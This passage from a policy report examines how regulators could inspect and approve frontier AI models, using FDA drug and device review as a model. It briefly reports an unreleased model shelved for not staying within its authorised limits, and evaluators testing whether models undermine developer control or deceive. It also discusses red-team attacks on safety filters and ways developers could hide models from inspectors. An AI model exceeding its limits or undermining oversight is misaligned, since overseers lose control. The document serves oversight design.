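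**Security of the weights.** Inspectors need to know who can copy the weights and who has done so, and they should be allowed to attempt a theft themselves. A typical fault would be a former employee's account that still works. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems exposed, and they report that at least two frontier companies have had research-related secrets stolen. A company may not know about a successful theft, so its records could show no sign of one.

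To check how a developer uses its models internally, an inspector would need a list of every model running inside the company and what each is allowed to do, along with transcripts of the models' work. The inspector might find that an unreleased model has access to systems when the safety case had ruled out that access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack. A model left off the list would be the easiest thing for the developer to hide.

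Inspectors can compare the official incident log with alerts from monitoring software, meeting minutes and staff messages. It would be a fault if nobody followed up an alert, or if engineers discussed an incident but never logged it. An empty log could mean that nothing happened or that nobody was looking, and interviews help to distinguish the two. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers before any approval regime begins.

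**Computing power.** Inspectors can use scheduling logs, purchase records and cloud bills to add up the work that a developer's chips did, then compare the total with the training runs and services the developer has declared. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day in total, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 23 days. If the developer couldn't account for 5% of a year's use, the gap would be about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for most of another such run. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards might take only 10²² operations, which these chips could do in under four minutes. Inspectors could therefore use computing records to detect a secret frontier model, but probably not a secret altered copy of a declared one. They would also miss chips that the developer rented under another name.

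Inspectors could check whether the safeguards described in a developer's safety case are in use. For example, the safety case may describe a filter that blocks requests about dangerous viruses. Inspectors can read the live system's settings and send forbidden requests from ordinary customer accounts without telling the company. They might find that the filter is off for one large customer. If the company could recognise the inspectors' accounts, it could give them stricter safeguards than everyone else.

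### Levels of assurance

How much an inspection proves depends on how long it lasts, what the inspectors can see and whether they assume the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with remote access to several versions and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
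| 2. Moderate | Months, with samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | Hidden training runs and problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with access to all models, decisions and relevant staff messages | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
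| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, short-notice visits and tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

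Auditors at level 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, an assumption Ranbaxy would have violated. This is a bigger problem than cost, because $1 million is only 1% of a $100 million training run. A company has more reason to deceive an auditor when a bad report would keep its product off the market, so an approval law would need a higher level of assurance than a voluntary audit. Until level 3 is practical, a regulator should treat a clean level 2 audit as good evidence against sloppiness but weak evidence against fraud.

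### Powers under existing laws

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

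The developer writes much of the standard it has to meet. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what the developer's published safety framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed a weak framework. Developers don't have to pass the audit before releasing a model, and because it is annual, they could release several models between audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

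SB 315 does more to help inspectors hear from employees. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the people who use it and give directors quarterly summaries of the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, addressed who may act as an auditor. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither version required developers to undergo an audit. Rules for auditors like these would complement the Illinois law, which depends heavily on the quality of the auditors developers hire.

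The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

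Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission test a model without the provider's consent, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. But it doesn't let the Commission enter a developer's offices, search its records for unreported tests or interview its engineers. It would be most useful for checking a model's abilities and safeguards, and least useful for finding a model the Commission didn't know about.

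### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The deepest inspections so far have been voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access.

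Six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture details. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

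Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose its examiner or end the supervision.

A separate METR study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, better shows what such access can reveal. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

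METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement could matter to a regulator, and an outsider relying only on Anthropic's report would have had little basis for METR's judgment.

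Readers can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. His argument is reasonable for a public report but would not apply to a confidential report to a regulator. The FDA routinely bases decisions on trade secrets that it doesn't publish.

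OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

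OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides on requests for further access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. It can report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

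Access to staff is the weakest part. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. Under similar rules, Dinesh Thakur might never have told the FDA's inspectors what he knew about Ranbaxy.

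OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Both programmes still go well beyond an ordinary pre-release test. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested capabilities over 10 business days of remote access, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

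### Government inspectors or private auditors

Private auditors find it hard to be independent of companies that choose them and control their access. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, but it still relies on the company for computing power and access.

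Government inspectors, like private auditors, are not automatically independent. The federal testing centre CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). An agency that needs a company's goodwill to see its models has some of the same reasons as a private auditor to avoid offending it. A law that compelled access would remove those reasons, and if the company still refused, only a government inspector could get a warrant.

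Private auditors have the advantage in skill. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the US go straight into industry, which pays more than universities or government can. Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. The volume of records may overwhelm even good evaluators. Three researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

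Both kinds of inspector would see secrets valuable to a rival company or a foreign government. Brundage and colleagues recommend having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and making them wait before moving to or from a developer. *Certified Safe* recommends similar security for the regulator's own staff. Leaving sensitive records at the developer would also keep every company's secrets from being collected in one government database.

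Some tests require an inspector with a security clearance. For example, judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon may require classified knowledge of which steps are hardest. Contractors can hold clearances, but the government decides who gets them and what they see. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary at level 4, partly for this reason.

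A mix of private auditors and government inspectors makes the most sense. The regulator could accredit the auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from fees charged to all developers. Government inspectors would lead each inspection, handle the classified tests and use the legal power to enter. Developers would then have no say in who inspects them. Illinois, by contrast, has developers hire their own auditors, and the FDA lets some device makers pick an accredited inspector.

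### An inspection plan for one release

The following plan is an illustration with invented figures. A developer wants to release a closed model. In its safety case, the developer reports 200 test results and claims that the model, with its safeguards, gives amateurs no substantial help in making a biological weapon. The regulator sends eight people for 20 working days: a lead inspector, two records analysts, three testers (including a biologist with a security clearance), a computing specialist and a security specialist.

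| Working days | Task | People | Person-days | Records and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Calculate the hash of the weights and list every version of the model | 8 | 16 | Weights, system settings, list of internal models |
| 3–8 | Trace reported results to the original logs | 3 | 18 | Experiment database, including abandoned tests |
| 3–14 | Repeat important tests and attack the safeguards | 3 | 36 | Model with and without safeguards, and its step-by-step reasoning |
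| 3–8 | Account for computing power | 1 | 6 | Scheduling logs, chip purchases, cloud bills |
| 3–8 | Check who could copy the weights | 1 | 6 | Access logs, staff accounts |
| 9–14 | Investigate internal use and incidents, and interview 20 people | 5 | 30 | Transcripts, alerts, staff messages |
| 15–17 | Compare the release system with the tested one and follow up problems | 8 | 24 | Live settings, ordinary customer accounts |
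| 18–20 | Hear the developer's response and write the report | 8 | 24 | Draft findings and corrections |

The inspection would take a total of 160 person-days. At an assumed $3,000 per person-day, it would cost $480,000, not counting computing power for the tests. That is within the estimated range for a level 1 audit, though this plan gives inspectors much of the access of level 2. It costs less than a full level 2 audit because it covers only one release and one main claim. The work would barely fit into the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA, and only if the developer had every record ready on the first day.

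The inspectors, not the developer, should choose the 20 people to interview and the results to trace. The interviewees should include some people who have recently left. If the inspectors picked 40 of the 200 results at random and the developer had falsified 10, they would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false result. If the developer had falsified only one, the chance would be 20%. The inspectors should therefore trace every result on which the claim about biological weapons depends and sample the rest at random.

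## Reviewing in time and weighing the two kinds of error

After a regulator has inspected a developer and read its safety case, it still has to decide whether to approve the model, and the public can't use the model in the meantime. If the model is safe, each week of review delays the benefits to users. The FDA has spent more than thirty years trying to decide faster without approving more bad drugs.

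### The FDA's targets, fees and staff

In the late 1980s, the median FDA drug review took 29 months, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby group. Over 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, and almost 60% were available there for more than a year before the FDA approved them. Some makers may have applied abroad first, so the FDA may not have been responsible for the whole gap.

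In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to meet review targets. Under commitments that run until September 2027, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drugs within 10 months. The target is 6 months for priority applications, which cover drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review, so the total wait is about 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one. A separate agreement with device makers covers the same years.

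| Application | Target for a decision | Share due on time | Fee for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, standard | 10 months after the 60-day check | 90% | $4,600,753 |
| New drug, priority | 6 months after the 60-day check | 90% | $4,600,753 |
| Device, premarket approval | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | 90% | $636,732 |
| Device, De Novo | 150 days | 70% | $191,020 |
| Device, 510(k) | 90 days | 95% | $28,653 |

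The drug fee figures come from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and the device fee figures from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The review-time targets for devices exclude days when the agency is waiting for the maker to answer a question.

The FDA usually meets its time targets for deciding on drug applications, though a refusal also counts as a decision. Of the applications for new kinds of drugs that it received in fiscal year 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority ones on time and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Across all new drug applications from that year, it approved 76% of priority and 68% of standard ones on the first attempt, according to preliminary figures. A company whose application is refused has to fix the problems, and the FDA may then take another six months to review a major resubmission.

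The FDA's median time from submission to approval for novel products was 11.7 months in 2024 and had been rising slowly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the agency's proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 keep the same review-time targets for new drugs.

These reviews are expensive. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, the drug programme cost $1.76 billion in fiscal year 2025 and used the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. Fees covered 77% of that cost. Companies filed 157 new drug and biologic applications that year, by the FDA's count, but the same staff also oversee human trials and review thousands of manufacturing changes. Funding doesn't guarantee enough reviewers. The FDA filled only 24 of the new posts it had promised industry in 2025, compared with 100 the year before.

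The FDA aims to collect a fifth of its drug fees from applications and the rest from annual charges on drugs already approved, which keeps its income steadier when few companies apply. Small companies can get the fee waived on their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers mainly for models already in use, though relying on fees can make a regulator too friendly to the companies that pay them.

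### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into an index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, a model that led the index when its developer applied for approval would fall behind about five newer models by the end of an eight-month priority review, and about seven by the end of a standard review.

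If every developer had to wait equally long, though, they could still release their models in the same order, only later. Unequal waits would do more harm to competition, for example if one company's reviewers were slower or a foreign rival didn't need approval at all.

An AI review could also be much shorter than a drug review, since computers can run many of the tests at once and a regulator can start work while the model is being trained. The inspection plan described earlier required eight people for 20 working days, or 160 person-days, for one release. Suppose a regulator reviewed 30 models a year and spent as long reading each application as it did on each inspection. It would need 9,600 person-days a year, or about 44 full-time staff. Even if the true figure were five times as high, the agency would be tiny compared with the FDA's drug programme. It would have more trouble finding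 people with the necessary skills than paying them.

Existing government testers have far less money than the FDA. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has reported funding of £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Neither body was set up to decide whether a company may sell its model, so neither has paid for the lawyers, inspectors and hearings that such decisions require. If 30 applicants a year each paid the full drug fee, the fees would raise about $138 million, more than both budgets combined. The fee would add less than 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train.

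### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a product that turns out to be harmful, or by refusing or delaying one that would have done good. Frances Kelsey avoided the first error with thalidomide, but she would have made the second if the drug had been harmless.

The two errors also attract different amounts of blame. Journalists can find the people hurt by an approved drug, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious. A developer has the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue with every month of delay and many of the people harmed by a dangerous model may not be its customers.

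A regulator can always approve fewer dangerous products by rejecting more safe ones, and vice versa. To reduce both errors at once, it needs better evidence, which usually takes more time or money.

### What happened to new drugs after 1962

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that drugs work, reduced the number of new drugs. He used data from before 1962 to model how many would have appeared each year without the amendments, based mainly on the size of the prescription market. The average fell from about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 between 1963 and 1970. Using his model, Peltzman attributed nearly all of this fall to the law.

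He also checked whether the law had helped by keeping many useless drugs off the market. If it had, doctors should have given up on drugs introduced before 1962 more often than on those introduced later, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

Peltzman's count of new drugs had already begun to fall before the law passed, so the amendments may not explain the whole drop. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas partly addressed this problem in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not adopted such strict rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had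 causes common to both countries, but the extra fall is consistent with regulation roughly doubling the cost of a new drug.

The evidence that the law did little good is weaker. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's estimates of consumers' losses in a 1975 comment on his article. Peltzman's method depends on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work, which is hard to do without a controlled trial. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years. Counting new drugs also gives an ineffective sedative the same weight as a cure for a fatal infection.

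The 1962 law probably slowed innovation and also removed many worthless drugs. AI developers could face a similar slowdown, but nobody can estimate its size from the experience with drugs, because the costs of a software test and a three-year clinical trial are so different.

### How strict a trial should be

A typical drug trial is designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked whether that limit makes sense for every disease.

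They assigned a value to the harm from each error. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. They estimated the harm of rejecting a good drug from data on how much death and disability each disease causes, then calculated the trial size and error limit that would minimize expected harm.

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was roughly 25%, ten times the usual one. A patient with little time left loses a lot if a good drug fails its trial, but comparatively little by taking a useless one. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, the best limit was a little over 1%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

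One weakness of this approach is that companies respond to the rules. If a useless drug had a one in four chance of passing, companies would probably test more doubtful drugs, and a larger share of approvals would be mistakes. The principle is still sound, and an AI regulator could apply it by varying the evidence it requires according to what a model can do. It might accept weaker evidence for a model that helps hospitals repair their computer systems during a wave of attacks, and demand much stronger evidence for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

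### When a review is worth the delay

A simple rule can combine these costs. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the review would catch, and *L* the loss that a dangerous model would cause. The review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*. Its cost is the delay in months, *d*, multiplied by the benefit that users lose each month, *B*, plus *W*, the expected cost of wrongly refusing safe models. The review is worthwhile if

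*p* × *s* × *L* > *d* × *B* + *W*.

*B* is only the extra benefit of the new model over the ones people already have. For example, if 50 million people would each get $20 more value a month from the new model, *B* would be $1 billion.

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of dangerous models, the delay is two months (about the longest review the American AI Security Act would allow), *B* is $1 billion and *L* is $1 trillion. Setting wrongful refusals aside, the review costs $2 billion and prevents *p* × $300 billion in losses, so it pays if *p* is above about 0.67%.

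| Change to one guess | Review pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67% |
| Reviewers catch only 10% of dangerous models | 2% |
| The delay lasts 12 months | 4% |
| The new model is worth $10 billion a month | 6.7% |
| A dangerous model causes a loss of $100 billion | 6.7% |
| A dangerous model causes a loss of $10 trillion | 0.067% |

People who disagree about several of these guesses can reach opposite conclusions. A sceptic might assume that reviewers would catch 10% of dangerous models after a six-month delay, that *B* is $5 billion and that *L* is $100 billion. Review would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above 300%, which is impossible. A supporter might assume that reviewers would catch half after a one-month delay, that *B* is $500 million and that *L* is $10 trillion. A *p* of 0.01% would then be enough. Neither set of guesses is absurd, yet the two thresholds differ by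 a factor of 30,000.

A threshold of 0.67% also implies large expected losses. If developers released 30 frontier models a year and each had that chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss would be about $200 billion a year. Someone who thinks that estimate is too high should be reluctant to support a two-month review of every frontier model on these assumptions. They could still support reviewing the few models whose new abilities make them much riskier than the rest.

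Wrongful refusals raise the threshold. If the regulator wrongly held back 5% of safe models for an extra six months each, the threshold would rise to about 0.77%. If it held back 20% of them for a year, the threshold would be about 1.5%. Stricter tests would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more safe ones. With *p* at 1%, *L* at $1 trillion and a six-month wait for each wrongly refused model, catching one more percentage point of the dangerous models would save $100 million per model reviewed. Wrongly refusing one more percentage point of the safe ones would cost about $59 million. Stricter tests would therefore be worthwhile as long as they refused fewer than about 1.7 extra points of safe models for each extra point of dangerous models they caught.

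Carpenter and Ezell warn against naive rules that treat the loss, *L*, as infinite. Such a rule would justify a permanent ban, as well as any review with the slightest chance of catching a dangerous model, however long it took. They argue that imagining the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible response, and that regulators should also consider how people would probably react to a developing disaster.

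The rule also leaves out the cost of the tests themselves, which Carpenter and Ezell consider the main cost of this kind of regulation. And it assumes that refusing a model prevents the whole loss. If there were a 50% chance that another developer's similar model would cause the same disaster anyway, the threshold would double to about 1.3%. A refusal is therefore worth less when developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction are close to building similar models.

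### The case that approval would slow AI down

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made one of the best-known cases against approval in 2023, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that requiring approval would lead to stagnation and could cause the United States to lose its lead in computing. Companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished. Each official sign-off would also give opponents of AI another chance to block progress, and developers might move to countries with lighter rules.

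They also doubt that a single agency could have the right expertise. AI is used in every industry, and judging its risks in policing takes different knowledge from judging them in music. An agency responsible for all of it would have power over the whole economy, and established companies could help write its rules and make it harder for new competitors to enter. Thierer and Chilson would rather examine each application separately and strengthen the agencies that already oversee it.

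Their point about speed is strong against anything like a 12-month drug review. Under the rule, lengthening the delay from two months to twelve makes approval six times harder to justify. The point is weaker against a short review of a few powerful models, which would exempt nearly all AI software. Their preference for existing agencies makes sense for products such as medical devices, but no industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

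Under an American approval law, a developer that moved abroad would still need approval to sell in the United States, just as foreign drug companies do. But a developer could sell elsewhere first, as drug companies did in the 1980s, and American businesses would then wait for tools that their foreign competitors already had. Published model weights would be even harder to control, because anyone in the United States could download them from a foreign server. An agreement between several countries would reduce both problems, and so would a review short enough that avoiding it wasn't worth the trouble.

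### What approval adds besides a yes or no

A review can do some good even if it never catches a dangerous model. Companies that need approval test more before they apply, as Carpenter and Ting's model predicts. Some will find a fault and fix it, and others will drop the AI model. These effects lower *p* but don't appear in *s*, so a regulator that refused nobody might have prevented a disaster or achieved nothing, and its record of decisions alone would not show which.

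The AI Now Institute emphasises that approval can produce public knowledge. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was about as opaque as AI companies are today. The agency now makes companies study their drugs and hand over large amounts of internal documentation, which it reworks for public release. It also analyses the data itself and sometimes disagrees with the companies' conclusions. According to the institute's full report, Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

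Similar records for AI would help outside auditors and give enforcement agencies something to examine after an accident. The AI Now Institute concedes that producing them would make development more expensive and could discourage open experimentation. Small companies might also worry about revealing an unfinished product to larger rivals. The institute suggests considering whether a regulator could publish enough for others to check its conclusions without publishing everything a company submitted.

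Part of this knowledge would be about benefits. The AI Now Institute points out that policymakers have concentrated on the risks of AI and rarely asked developers for evidence that their systems work. A regulator using the rule above would need such evidence, because *B* is as much a guess as *p*. Developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate *B*, and requiring them to measure what a new model does better than the last one would at least give officials a specific figure to challenge.

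A company is most willing to produce this information while it needs permission to sell, and the AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market. A regulator that approved models quickly and asked for the missing studies later would have much less leverage to get them.

### What a regulator could have added to OpenAI's decision

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No law required OpenAI to stop, and it accepted the commercial cost of delay in a market where the lead lasts about seven weeks.

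This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a model voluntarily. It also affects the calculation, because a regulator should get credit only for catching dangerous models that developers would otherwise have released. If reviewers could catch 30% of dangerous models but developers would already have withheld two-thirds of those, *s* would be only 10%. Review would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above 2%, three times the original threshold.

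One case can't show how often developers would do this. The public is more likely to hear that a company shelved a model than that it ignored a worrying test result. A developer's own calculation also leaves out much of the harm to other people. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million a month, and the company could lose at most $100 billion in a $1 trillion disaster because it can't pay out more than it owns. With the same two-month delay and 30% detection rate, testing would be worthwhile for the company only if *p* were above about 3.3%. If *p* were between 0.67% and 3.3%, the company would do better by skipping the test, even though testing would be worthwhile for society.

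A regulator would therefore be most useful when the evidence of danger is worrying but not overwhelming. GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been such a case, because if the model broke its limits often enough, businesses might have refused to use it, and OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to wait. A regulator would have made less difference to the decision to stop than to the decision about when to release the model, because OpenAI would have had to convince someone with no revenue at stake that it had fixed the problem.

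A regulator could also have told other developers what went wrong. If a common training method had caused the fault, companies using the same method would want to know before their own releases. OpenAI has little reason to help its competitors by explaining the fault in detail, but a regulator with the test records could warn them without revealing how OpenAI built the model.

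## Handling updates, new harms and withdrawal after approval

After a drug is approved, its maker may move production to a bigger plant or want to sell the drug for a second disease, and patients may report side effects that no trial found. Frontier AI models change far more often than drugs, so an approval law for them needs rules for updates as well as ways to detect new harms and withdraw approval.

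### Changes to an approved product

The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by how much they could affect its quality, under the rule *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR). A company needs approval before it sells a drug with a major change, such as a different sterilisation method. For a moderate change, such as some new kinds of packaging, the company notifies the FDA and may start selling the changed drug 30 days later unless the agency objects. The company lists minor changes, such as using less of a colouring, in its annual report.

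A company can usually add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its notice, because waiting could hurt patients. An AI law should make a similar exception so that a developer that finds a way past its own filter can fix the filter without first getting permission.

FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes a similar pattern for devices. The maker needs approval before adding a new use, and may need to file a whole new application for a new generation of the device. It doesn't have to tell the agency about a change in the colour of a label, and when it rewords an internal procedure, it can just keep a note in its own files.

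The last column of this table suggests how a regulator could apply the same approach to AI.

| Requirement | Drug or device example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| New application | New generation of a device | Newly trained weights |
| Approval before the change | New use for a device | A tool that lets the model act in new ways |
| Notice, then a 30-day wait | Some new drug packaging | Converting the weights to less precise numbers |
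| Notice only | Stronger warning on a drug | Stricter filter |
| Neither | New label colour on a device | Redesigned menu in the app |

A 30-day wait is long for AI developers, since the typical lead lasts only about seven weeks. The FDA speeds up updates to medical software by approving some changes before the company makes them.

### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI:

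1. The maker describes each change it plans to make. It states how often it expects to make the change, whether software will make it automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.
2. The maker writes a protocol for making and testing each change. This covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and tell users. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
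3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the maker later changes the device, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.

The plan can't change the device's intended use. If a significant change falls outside the plan, or the maker skips part of the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission before releasing the change. Selling the changed device without one is generally illegal.

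The maker must compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This prevents the gradual decline that can occur under 510(k) clearance.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects instability about as well as before. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contains no test of whether the predictions are right.

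### A plan for a frontier model

Suppose a regulator has approved a closed model on the claim that, with its safeguards, it gives amateurs no substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer expects to retrain its filter for dangerous biology requests every few weeks and includes this in its plan.

The protocol requires outside testers to try 3,000 new attacks on the whole system. The filter passes if no more than eight succeed, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of attacks like these would get through. It must also allow at least 98% of a set of harmless biology questions, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. In March, a retrained filter lets five attacks through and allows 99% of the harmless questions. The developer installs it the same day and files the results.

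In April, the developer wants to connect the model to a laboratory that runs experiments by remote control. The weights and the filter stay the same, but an amateur who lacks the skill to grow a virus could have the laboratory do it, and none of the 3,000 test attacks covered this. The change is outside the plan, so the developer needs a new approval.

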